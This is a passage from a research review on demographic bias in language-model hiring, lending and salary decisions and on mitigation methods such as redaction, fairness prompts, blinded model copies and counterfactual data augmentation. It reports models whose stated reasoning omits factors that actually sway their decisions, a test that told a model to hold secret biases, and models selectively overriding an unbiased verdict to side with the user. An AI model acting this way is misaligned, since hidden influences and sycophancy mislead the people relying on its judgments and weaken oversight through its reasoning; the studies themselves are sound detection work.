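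GPT-oss-120b's average gap was near zero, even though many of its decisions changed with the name. It gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, of which 1,382 favored the white name and 1,421 the black one. Gemma 4 had a clear gap in favor of black names but changed its decision only a fifth as often. Some of these changes may be due to the particular names rather than race. Pairs with two white names would show how often that happens, but the audit didn't include any.

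The practical effect of a gap also depends on how many candidates a model accepts. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of candidates, so a gap of 2.12 points hardly changed the chance of a callback, but the model rejected candidates with black names about a quarter more often. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only 25% and had a gap of 5.8 points, so it called back roughly 22% of the men and 28% of the women. That is a ratio of 79%, which narrowly fails the four-fifths rule.

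In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries from résumés. They turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Education, skills and work history stayed the same, but the versions differed in names, titles, pronouns, group memberships and a few descriptions, for example "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for the matching woman. Each model read every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

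The descriptions complicate this result, because an employer might have a legitimate reason to pay a technical lead more. Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 of the résumés and combined men's names and pronouns with the women's descriptions, and women's names and pronouns with the men's descriptions. In the recruiter role, a man's name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of four models. The masculine descriptions alone raised it by 1.0% to 2.5% in all four. In the expert role, the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect in only one model.

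### Why the audits disagree

Most recent models favored women for interviews in one audit, while all the models favored men on pay in the other. For GPT-4o-mini, which was tested in both, differences in the descriptions may account for the whole apparent conflict. It called women back 1.85 points more often than men, but as a recruiter it estimated men's salaries 1.2% higher. When the descriptions were identical, its salary estimates were 0.4% lower for men, a difference that could be due to chance.

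They can't account for it in DeepSeek or Llama, where men's names and pronouns alone raised the salary estimate. (The two audits may have used different versions of these models.) The question the model is asked probably matters too. Men earn more than women on average, so a model that predicts an applicant's pay may reproduce that gap. The same model may favor women for interviews if its later training discouraged discrimination against them. Keita and colleagues also point to the difference between interview decisions and salary estimates, but didn't test whether it explains the conflict.

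Earlier audits also had conflicting results. According to the review by Keita and colleagues, one found that models favored white over Hispanic applicants in hiring emails, and that acceptance rates shifted across 820 wordings of the prompt. In another, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores and black men lower ones. A test that compared only black and white applicants, without separating men from women, could miss much of that second pattern.

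Ordinary variation between a model's answers can also look like bias. In the November study, GPT-4o-mini recommended jobs for each résumé, and its top five for the male and female versions had an average overlap of only 0.37, where 1 means identical lists. But in a smaller check on eight other résumés, the average overlap was 0.53 between answers to male and female versions and 0.52 between two answers to the same prompt. Low overlap by itself was therefore not evidence that gender affected the recommendations.

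### Reasons the model doesn't give

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but checking it for mentions of race or sex is an unreliable way to detect reliance on them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither answer gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, it cited religion 12.4% of the time.

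A model's reasoning is generated text, and the model can learn to write plausible explanations without learning to list everything that affects its answer. In borderline cases, the facts usually partly support either decision, so the model can find a plausible reason for whichever one it gives.

An unverbalized factor is something that changes a model's decision but never appears among its stated reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated procedure to find such factors without a list of suspects:

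1. A language model reads 30 of the task's inputs and proposes factors that might affect the decision. It doesn't see any answers from the model under test.
2. For each factor, it writes instructions for adding it to an input and for removing it. Another model discards factors whose edits would change something else as well.
3. The model under test answers the original inputs. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the procedure drops that factor.
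4. The model then answers edited pairs in growing batches, and McNemar's test checks whether the factor shifts its decisions. The procedure also drops factors that the model cites in more than 30% of the changed decisions, and those with almost no chance of reaching significance.

Testing many factors at the usual 5% significance level would produce false alarms, so the procedure divides that threshold by the number of factors. With 50 factors, a result needs a p-value of 0.1% or lower to count as significant.

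Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions tasks. Every unverbalized gender effect favored women, and every unverbalized racial or ethnic effect favored minorities. In hiring, the gaps were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than the 6 to 12 in a study by Karvonen and Marks that added details about the company. The callback audit of the 14 models found effects in the same direction.

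The procedure also found factors that nobody had suggested. QwQ-32B was 4 points more likely to interview candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. Two Gemma 3 models approved more loans when the application was formal in tone or suggested that the applicant spoke good English. Good English could easily be a proxy for national origin, which US law bars lenders from considering.

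To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed one model to favor or disfavor 20 factors, either secretly or openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly left out all 40 open ones. This is good evidence that it can detect deliberate biases, but those may be stronger and easier to find than accidental ones.

Under the 30% rule, "unverbalized" means only "rarely cited". More seriously, the procedure counts a factor as cited even when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentions demographic details and then calls them irrelevant to the loan. The procedure would miss a model that did this but still let those details affect its decision, so Grok's short list of unverbalized factors is weak evidence that it ignores them.

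The effect sizes that Arcuschin and colleagues report may be too large, because strict statistical tests tend to select effects that chance has exaggerated. The paper describes these sizes as lower bounds because the tests remove borderline findings, but that reasoning supports a lower bound only on the number of factors. A third of the reported effects also have 95% error bars that include zero, so the overall direction is more convincing than any single figure.

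### From test pairs to real applicants

Besides race or sex, a name may suggest social class and, since names go in and out of fashion, age. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to compare names by the mother's education, and found little relation between social background and callbacks. This is some evidence that class did not drive the employers' decisions in 2001 and 2002, but a language model could have learned different associations. Titles can also convey more than sex. In the salary study, replacing "Ms." with "Mrs." changed GPT-3.5's gender gap by about $500, probably because "Mrs." also indicates that a woman is married.

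Edits can also produce implausible people, and a model may react to the oddity instead of the intended cue. The loan applications included a Hindu named Miguel Garcia, and one of the hiring edits changed "Neil" to "Neila". The automated check for bad edits removed 42% of the proposed factors, which suggests how common bad edits are. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for a staffing company, warn that a model asked to rewrite a résumé for another group may also change how qualified the candidate seems. They recommend writing a neutral résumé first and adding the cue in a separate step.

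The tasks are simpler than real hiring. The callback audit gave each model only the employer, job title, location and date of the ad, and asked about one candidate at a time. Real systems often rank many applicants against a full job description. In their dialect experiments, Kondapally and colleagues found larger gaps when models compared two people side by side, so tests of single candidates may understate the bias in rankings.

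Swapping names also doesn't test for proxies. A model could ignore every name and still mark down graduates of women's colleges. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against black, female and older applicants. Finding out whether such software relies on proxies requires data on real applicants' qualifications and how they fared. Tamkin and colleagues regard studies of real applications as the gold standard, but note that they are expensive and raise privacy and ethical problems.

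## Does it work to hide the variable or to tell the model to ignore it?

The most obvious way to stop a model from using a variable is to delete it from the input. This works if nothing else in the input reveals the variable. Otherwise the model can use a proxy, and a simple calculation shows how much of the original effect the proxy restores.

Suppose a company trains a linear model to predict the scores that its managers gave to past applicants. The applicants belong to two groups of equal size and equal ability, but the managers took 10 points off everyone in group B. The company deletes group membership from the data but keeps a permitted feature, whether the applicant attended a certain college. In group B, 90% of applicants attended it, compared with 10% in group A.

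Among people who went to the college, 90% are in group B, so their past scores are 9 points too low on average. Among everyone else, 10% are in group B, and the scores are 1 point too low on average. The model therefore learns to subtract 8 points for attending the college. This lowers group B's predicted scores by an average of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 points and group A's by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 points, leaving a gap of 6.4. Deleting the variable removes only about a third of the penalty, and members of group A who went to the college now lose 8 points as well.

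Deleting group membership from the data caused the shift. If it had been included, the model would have attributed all 10 points to group membership and none to the college. The company could then have removed the gap by scoring every applicant as a member of group A. But this requires knowing each person's group and training the model, so it doesn't help an employer who writes prompts for a language model that somebody else has trained.

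Additional proxies leave more of the gap in place. In a linear model like this one, the share of the gap that remains after deleting the group variable equals the share of the variation in group membership that the remaining features predict. One feature that matches membership 70% of the time leaves a gap of 1.6 points. Ten such features, unrelated to one another within each group, leave 6.6 points, and twenty leave 7.9.

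### What anonymous text still reveals

Free text is full of weak clues of this kind. Names, clubs, languages, hobbies and turns of phrase carry some information about the writer, and a language model can combine them. In the dialect experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, the cue was the grammar of the tweets, so deleting a single word would not have removed it.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could infer ethnicity and gender from résumés without names. They wrote 100 résumés for real job ads in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, which differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies at the end. These details suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. The models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender.

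Languages alone were almost enough to identify ethnicity. Identifying gender took several clues together, much as in the calculation above. With only the languages visible, Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score for gender was 0.47. Adding activities raised it to 0.77, then volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98.

The details also affected decisions. When 18 models compared each version with a plain résumé that lacked the final section, the win rates of the best-treated and worst-treated groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers did best, and those with Malay and Indian markers did worst. Some of the gap may be legitimate, since a robotics club can suggest a useful skill. But when Tan and colleagues varied only the languages, the version with Chinese languages still won most often in all four models they tested. No ad required a particular language,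 though a model might reasonably guess that Mandarin is useful in Singapore. The markers were deliberately stereotypical, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less.

An employer could delete hobbies without losing much useful information. Other clues are harder to remove because they are part of what the model needs to read. In the salary study by Keita and colleagues, where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for only a third to three fifths of the gap between men and women. The rest came from descriptions such as "technical lead", which an employer would normally want to see.

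In medicine, the proxy can be the way staff write about patients. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) showed that a program could predict patients' self-reported race from nursing notes with explicit mentions of race removed. The most predictive words included descriptions of skin. Nurses should record symptoms such as paleness, redness and bruising for every patient, so deleting them to hide race would make the notes less useful to doctors.

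### Telling the model to ignore it

The alternative is to leave the variable in the prompt and tell the model not to use it. In an early test, Tamkin and colleagues added instructions to the DiscrimEval questions and gave them to Claude 2. In one instruction, they told the model that discrimination is illegal. In another, they told it that the person's full profile appeared only because of a technical quirk, and asked it to imagine a version without protected characteristics.

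Both worked well. The average discrimination score fell to about 0.15, equivalent to moving a 50% chance of "yes" to 54%. The model's answers before and after were about 92% correlated, so the instructions did not seem to distort its decisions. A gentler request to avoid discrimination reduced the score less.

That correlation is less reassuring than it looks, because it compares the new answers with the old biased ones rather than with the answers the model would give without knowing race or gender. It also doesn't detect a uniform shift, so it could be perfect even if an instruction made the model much more likely to say "yes" to everyone.

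Christian and Mazor (2026) made the missing comparison in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They started from the DiscrimEval questions but found faults in them. In two questions, such as one about permanently suspending someone's account, "no" was the better outcome for the person. The wording also varied with race and gender, so the same 60-year-old military recruit could be "elderly", "old" or "young". They rewrote 65 of the 70 scenarios as strict templates with two genders and four races, which produced 520 versions. Each scenario also had a blinded version, which left out race and gender and used "they".

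They tested GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. For each version, they measured how far the log-odds of "yes" were from those for the blinded version. The table gives the average distances.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided without knowing? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
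| Redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The question that asked most directly for a blinded answer did worst.

Yet the first three instructions mostly reduced bias between groups, though both models still favored black people, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them. Bias can shrink even as the answers move further from the blinded one. Suppose a model would approve a blinded application with a probability of 50%, but when it sees race, it gives a white applicant 62% and a black applicant 73%. In log-odds, these answers are 0.5 and 1.0 from the blinded one, so the gap between them is 0.5. If an instruction to ignore race raises both to 95%, the gap disappears, but each answer is now about 2.9 from the blinded one.

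Both models were more likely to say "yes" when the prompt told them to ignore race and gender. The averages also hid reversals in individual scenarios. In one about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favored men by 0.67 without any instruction but disfavored them by 1.95 when the prompt asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants. A uniform shift satisfies counterfactual invariance, because race no longer changes the answer. A lender who only has to treat groups alike might accept it, but would also approve loans that the same model would have refused on the facts. The effect of a shift also depends on the starting probability. A shift of 4.6 can raise a 10% chance of "yes" to 92%, but it raises a 99% chance only to 99.99%, which changes nothing in practice. Some of the added distance may come from the wording of the instructions,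 since almost any extra sentence can affect how readily a model says "yes".

The last row of the table comes from a more elaborate attempt. The researchers asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race or gender, inserted a correct rewrite as its reply, and then asked it to consider only that text. Race and gender no longer had a significant effect on the answers, but the answers were still far from the blinded ones because the original scenario was still in the conversation.

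Fairness instructions have had mixed results in other studies. In the salary study, a role description that included fairness training widened the gender gap in some models and narrowed it in others. Karvonen and Marks found that simple anti-bias prompts failed once a hiring task included realistic details about the company.

### Do newer models do better?

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and Qwen2.5-7B was small even then. Stronger models might be better at setting information aside. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested a similar ability by telling nine models to answer 470 forecasting questions using only what people knew before a certain date. The instruction did not reproduce real ignorance.

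In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models speak as game characters who could not hear or understand a remark in the prompt. A companion then asked the character about the remark. Eleven open models revealed its contents about 70 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, even though most could correctly state what the character had perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely did so, and GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within about one percentage point of the guessing rate.

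The better models' success could be fragile. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data. Similar format changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21. Giving the model only what its character could observe stopped the leaks altogether.

Keeping a secret is probably easier for a model than ignoring an influence, because it can check whether its reply mentions the hidden mirror in the warehouse but has no comparable way to check whether an applicant's sex has raised the probability of "yes". The strong role-play results are therefore encouraging, but they don't show that current models can give blinded judgments.

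### Asking a blinded copy

A person who has read an applicant's name can't forget it, but a language model can start a new conversation without it. Christian and Mazor therefore gave models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer. A model that receives a loan application can remove race and gender, send the rest to the copy and see what it would have decided without them.

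On their own, the models seldom did this. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never used it. Their redactions were also incomplete. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, but when told to ignore both, it left gendered pronouns in 33% of them, and Qwen did so in 78%. The models also left the question out of some calls, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation.

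Christian and Mazor therefore tested the rest of the procedure separately. They supplied a properly redacted call and the copy's answer, and let the model make the final decision. Both models nearly always followed the copy. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they were given no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage.

This is good evidence that models will use a blinded answer when they have one, but weaker evidence about whether they can obtain one in practice, because the researchers did the redacting. The scenarios stated race and gender outright, so removing a few words removed nearly all the information about them. A blinded copy of the model reading a real résumé would still see the languages and hobbies that Tan and colleagues studied. Where redaction works, a simple program could send the redacted text to the model and skip the first conversation.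 The tool's advantages are that a model could decide what to remove in cases nobody had planned for, and that the tool calls leave a record.

That record was most informative in a second experiment, on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, with a full account from each side. In the prompt, they labeled one account "my side" and the other "their side" and asked the model which it supported. Swapping only the labels moved the log-odds toward the user's side by an average of 16.1 for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1.

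Instructions did little for Qwen, whose bias stayed above 11. They helped GPT-4.1 more, but telling it not to be sycophantic overshot and produced a bias of 5.9 *against* the user. The blinded version called the parties by random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". With the copy's verdict in front of them, both models became much less sycophantic, though some bias remained. The reason was selective overriding. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't, and Qwen did so 94% and 89% of the time. (The difference was not significant for every instruction.)

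The model had the unbiased answer and departed from it, which is why Christian and Mazor call this knowing or intentional sycophancy. But the evidence doesn't show that the model did this knowingly or intentionally. The labels "my side" and "their side" were still in the conversation, so whatever first pushed the model toward the user could have done so again while it read the verdict. A user could keep the model from overriding the copy's answer by taking that answer as final.

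### Comparing two versions at every word

A program can also compare the original and redacted prompts while the model writes. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, run the same model on both versions at once. The redacted version replaces each sensitive word with a neutral marker of the same length, so that the two stay aligned. Before each token, the program blends the two sets of scores that the model gives to possible next tokens:

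blended score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × masked score.

At λ = 0 the blended model is the ordinary model, and at λ = 1 it is the model with the sensitive words hidden. The researchers typically used about 0.6. Suppose the model prefers "nurse" to "doctor" by 9 to 1 after "she", and has no preference when the pronoun is masked. Blending at λ = 0.6 reduces the odds to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, so the pronoun has less influence but "nurse" still gets 71% of the probability shared by the two words.

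COFT then discards any token whose probability is below a threshold in either the blended or the masked version. It sets the threshold using separate texts so that the correct next token survives at least 90% of the time. A mathematical guarantee limits how often the filter discards the correct token at a single step, but it doesn't ensure that two groups will get the same answer.

On LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, COFT cut the rate of biased answers on BBQ from 27% to 14%. It also narrowed the gap in selection rates on a hiring dataset from 18.4 to 11.8 points. It hardly changed accuracy on mathematics problems, but it slowed text generation by about 10%. In a smaller comparison on biographies, having a language model rewrite the text in neutral terms lowered a bias score from 0.42 to 0.28, while COFT lowered it to 0.11.

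The last result is a little surprising, since a neutral rewrite should reveal less about the person than a blend that still includes the original. Fayyazi and colleagues explain that a rewrite cleans only the input and doesn't control the reasoning that follows. Their own method, COFT, has a related gap, because the original and masked versions both include the answer so far. If the answer repeats the applicant's sex, the masked version then contains it too. COFT also needs a person or program to find the words to mask. Fayyazi and colleagues say it doesn't detect hidden proxies, and suggest pairing it with a program that finds names, family roles and similar clues.

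### When prompting helps

Prompts have worked better in a medical task. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, asked models to read the social history in hospital notes and report whether the patient's drug use was current, past, or neither. Notes that didn't mention drug use counted as neither. Llama 3.1 70B often reported drug use that the notes didn't support, especially if the patient drank. The table shows how often it did so among patients with no recorded drug use.

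| Prompt | Notes with alcohol use | Notes without | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 |
| Three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 34.7 |
| Warning against assumptions | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 |

Prompting the model to reason step by step reduced its error rate on notes that mentioned alcohol use from 66% to 34%. Deleting the mentions of alcohol reduced it only to 55%, perhaps because other clues remained, such as smoking.

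The improvement is partly general, since all the prompts also made the model less likely to report drug use in notes without alcohol. The gap between notes with and without alcohol better reflects how much the model relies on the alcohol mentions. That gap hardly changed with examples or warnings and fell by about ten points with reasoning. The reasoning prompt also told the model to consider the examples provided, so it may be fairer to compare its result with the 48% the model reached with three examples. A false positive rate can also fall because a model reports less drug use overall, including real use.

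Even so, reasoning helped here, but it didn't reliably help in hiring. When Tan and colleagues asked their 18 models to explain each decision before giving it, the average gap between groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the head-to-head comparisons. Some models improved and others got worse.

The most likely explanation is that the hospital notes contain the answer. A note either records drug use or it doesn't, and a model that looks for the relevant sentence can find that there isn't one. The step-by-step prompt makes the model do that search, so the mention of alcohol has little effect on its answer. A loan application, by contrast, has no sentence that settles whether to approve it. The model has to weigh debts against income, and Arcuschin and colleagues found that its reasoning can support either result.

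The instructions also require different things of the model. "Report only what the note states" describes a procedure the model can carry out. "Decide as if you didn't know her race" requires it to predict its own output on a different input, which GPT-4.1 and Qwen did badly. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by giving the same model both kinds of instruction on the same task, and the hospital and hiring studies differ in many other ways.

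If it is right, employers would do better to replace the instruction "ignore gender" with specific questions that a résumé can answer, such as how many years the applicant has managed a team. A model could still be biased when combining the answers into a decision, but a fixed scoring rule could do that step instead. The employer could also check each answer against the résumé.

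## What does training on counterfactual data achieve?

Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited copies of training examples so that a variable no longer predicts the label. This changes what the model learns, whereas hiding a variable or writing an instruction leaves its parameters unchanged. The term covers two quite different procedures.

### Two ways to edit an example

One procedure changes the variable and keeps the label, which teaches the model that the variable doesn't matter:

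1. Choose the variable, such as gender, and list the words that express it.
2. Copy each training example and replace those words with their counterparts.
3. Give the copy the same label as the original.
4. Train on the originals and the copies together.

*It's All in the Name* (2019) describes an early version of counterfactual data augmentation that used 124 pairs of gendered words to swap the gender in sentences, turning "the woman cleaned the kitchen" into "the man cleaned the kitchen". Training on both sentences gives a model no basis for linking kitchens with women rather than men.

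The other procedure changes the label and as little else as possible, which teaches the model what does matter:

1. Take a training example and choose a different label.
2. Make the smallest edit to the text that makes the new label correct.
3. Leave everything else alone, including any shortcuts.
4. Train on both versions, each with its own label.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit texts so that their labels flipped. In a review of a sports film, a worker changed "worst ever scenes" to "wildest ever scenes" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. The words "sports movie" then appeared in both the negative original and the positive edit.

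The editor has to know which variable the model should ignore before swapping it. Changing a label only requires knowing what makes the label true, so the editor can do it without knowing which shortcuts the data contain.

### What swapping does to a shortcut

Suppose a shortcut matches the label in 900 of 1,000 training examples, so the log-odds of a match are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If we copy each example and swap the shortcut in the copy, 100 of the copies match and 900 don't. The combined data have 1,000 matches in 2,000 examples, so the log-odds are zero and the shortcut no longer helps the model predict the label.

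Suppose 30% of the edits fail and leave the text unchanged. Then 270 of the 900 copies that should stop matching still match, and only 70 of the 100 that should start matching do. The total is 900 + 270 + 70 = 1,240 matches in 2,000 examples, or 62%, which gives log-odds of 0.49.

Whether 0.49 is low enough depends on why the model should ignore the variable. In the restaurant example, a half-successful swap can be enough in practice, because the adjectives had log-odds of 1.39 and a pizza shortcut with 0.49 can't override them. More than three quarters of the edits would have to fail before it could. But if the variable is an applicant's group, a half-successful swap still leaves discrimination. Two applicants from different groups who would otherwise each have a 50% chance of approval get 62% and 38%.

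### Copies or weights?

A simpler way to balance the data is to reweight them, so that rare examples count for more in training. The weight of each example is

w = P(label) × P(shortcut) / P(label and shortcut together).

If both labels and both values of the shortcut are equally common, the 900 ordinary examples each get a weight of 0.56 and the 100 exceptions each get a weight of 5. The shortcut again has log-odds of zero, but the 100 exceptions now carry half the total training weight. A standard measure of effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls from 1,000 to 360. It would fall to about 40 if the shortcut matched the label 99% of the time.

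*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) compares mathematical bounds on the error of reweighting and augmentation. Only the reweighting bound gets worse as the variable and the label become more strongly related, but the augmentation bound includes a penalty for how far the edited texts differ from those that would have existed if the variable had been different. With unlimited data, reweighting also finds the right model, but augmentation needs less data because the editor supplies knowledge of how the variable affects the text.

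Feder and colleagues' argument depends on causal assumptions. In their main example, a model predicts a patient's condition from a note written by a hospital caregiver. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so the model can learn to diagnose from writing style. Feder and colleagues assume that only this link between condition and caregiver changes from one hospital to another. They also assume that each note contains all its information about the condition in a form that the caregiver's style doesn't affect.

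The copies must also be accurate. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A program that rewrites another caregiver's note in that style may add a made-up blood pressure reading. To prevent this, the program also uses patient data such as lab results and medications. The method then assumes that, among patients with the same data, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what each caregiver would have written, and that any of these patients could have seen any of the caregivers.

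For the hospital notes, Feder and colleagues edited numerical representations instead of text. They took the representation of a patient's earlier note and added the change they observed in a similar patient whose final note came from a different caregiver. On notes from other hospitals, training with these edited copies raised precision (the share of reported conditions that are real) by more than 7 points and recall (the share of real conditions that the model reports) by more than 8 points over ordinary training. It also beat reweighting.

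The researchers then introduced a correlation of 0.72 between a restaurant review's rating and whether the review mentioned food. A language model rewrote each review as if the writer had said either more or less about the food, using similar reviews as a guide.

| Training | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, planted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 84% | 68% |
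| Extra reviews from a language model | 80% | 62% |
| Rewrites guided by similar reviews | 84% | 75% |

Adding reviews written without regard to the shortcut gave slightly worse results than adding none, so the gain from counterfactual data came from changing the right variable, not from having more text.

### When a swap goes wrong

Swapping words from a list can break grammar, since "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". It can also alter phrases that don't describe people, such as "Black Friday" and "white wine". *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), which uses swapped pairs in reinforcement learning, uses the neighboring words to choose the pronoun and leaves such phrases unchanged. In some languages, other words must also change to agree with the swapped noun's gender. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*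 (2023) parses Spanish, French and Italian sentences to make these changes. *FairFlow* (2024) replaces the word lists with a trained rewriting model.

In English, these errors seem rare enough to tolerate. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports 22 mistakes in a check of 500 swapped sentences, most of them mismatched pronouns. Even if every mistake were a complete failure, the shortcut in the example above would keep log-odds of only 0.07.

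Swaps can also create impossible people, as in "he has hot flashes because of menopause", an example from *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024). The usual remedy is to filter the swapped copies. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of how models interpret pronouns, rejects swaps that contradict common knowledge, such as a historical figure of the wrong sex, and swaps that change the right answer. Filtering also helps a model keep using sex where it should, as in a medical question about menopause, where sex is a stable feature.

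A more serious problem is that other features should often change along with the variable. In the earlier hiring example, deleting group membership still left a gap of 6.4 points because the model used a college as a proxy. Swapping only the stated group leaves the same gap, since the college is associated with low scores in both the originals and the copies. If the editor also assigns each copy a college at the other group's rate, the college stops predicting the score and the gap closes. Doing this with real résumés requires a causal model of how group membership affects people's lives, as counterfactual fairness does.

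Names are an easier case. One early system did not swap gendered words that referred to a named person, to avoid calling Queen Elizabeth a king. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) argues that anonymizing names in training doesn't remove the link between names and gender when a model processes real text, which contains names. *It's All in the Name* also swaps the names, pairing male and female names that are about equally common and equally typical of one sex.

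A language model can make all these changes at once, but it may add its own biases, for example by making a candidate sound less qualified after changing her name. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* avoids using a language model for the edits, partly because of this risk and partly because of the cost. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses several language models to judge each edit, though they may miss the same problems as the model that made it. *UNMASK* (2026) writes each suspected shortcut as a rule that a program can evaluate as true or false. This check is more objective, but it only works for shortcuts simple enough to write as such a rule.

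Editing can also leave traces that let a model tell edited copies from originals. The model can then learn that the shortcut works in originals and fails in copies. Every text it meets after training will look like an original, so it will use the shortcut again. Kaushik and colleagues considered this danger and found that a language model could distinguish original film reviews from revised ones 77% of the time. At that rate, a shortcut that matched 90% of the originals and 10% of the copies would match 72% of the texts that look original, which gives log-odds of 0.94. On pairs of short sentences, the model did little or no better than guessing. Nobody has shown that a model exploits these traces, but training a detector to check for them is an easy precaution.

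### Teaching the model what matters

Kaushik and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on 1,707 original film reviews. It correctly classified 80% of new original reviews but only 51% of reviews that workers had edited to reverse the label, no better than guessing. After training on both kinds, it correctly classified 84% of the originals and 87% of the edited reviews. Linear models trained on only one kind had treated "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of complaint. The workers had no reason to edit these words, so in the combined data each appeared with both labels and lost its influence.

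BERT, an early language model, relied less on such words, and its accuracy fell only from 87% on ordinary reviews to 82% on revised ones. Adding revised reviews to its training data still helped more than adding the same number of ordinary ones when it was tested on text from other sources. Its accuracy was 85% instead of 80% on Amazon reviews, and 83% instead of 79% on tweets.

Editing reviews by hand cost $10,778, so others automated it. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, replaced important words with their antonyms. Changing "boring" to "interesting" in "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" produced a favorable review that still contained "free", so the classifier stopped treating "free" as a sign of a negative review. With about 50 words chosen by people, this worked about as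 well as 1,700 hand-edited reviews.

When editors revise texts to reverse their labels, any feature they leave unchanged appears equally often with both labels. Training on the original and edited texts therefore teaches a model to ignore unedited stable features as well as shortcuts, a flaw that swapping a variable doesn't share. For example, if editors turn praise into complaint only by changing adjectives, the model learns to ignore remarks about slow service.

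Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show that counterfactual data can fail when editors change only some of the relevant features. Their example is a caption about two children eating pizza, which an editor can contradict by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the model learns nothing about numbers and may lose what it had already learned about them. In a simple linear model with features of equal variance, they prove that partial editing does worse than no editing when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the stable signal.

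One experiment compared two language models. One was fine-tuned on 700 sentence pairs and 700 versions edited only by inserting words, and the other was trained on 1,400 unedited pairs.

| Edits in the test | Trained on insertions | Trained on unedited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 79% | 75% |
| Replaced words | 68% | 75% |
| Negation | 55% | 69% |

Including more kinds of edits in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on sentences from other sources. But with all kinds included, edited data outperformed unedited data only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples, probably because larger ordinary datasets cover more of the features that matter. The edits also strengthened an existing correlation between words like "not" and contradiction, and models trained on the edited data made more mistakes when a negated sentence wasn't a contradiction.

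Two methods from 2025 are meant to overcome this narrowness. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of altered copies of each example. In the first, a language model edits the text so that its label changes. The second hides a few words that seem irrelevant to the label. An extra term in the training objective moves the trained model's representation of each example toward the second kind of copy and away from the first. The table compares accuracy on three tests.

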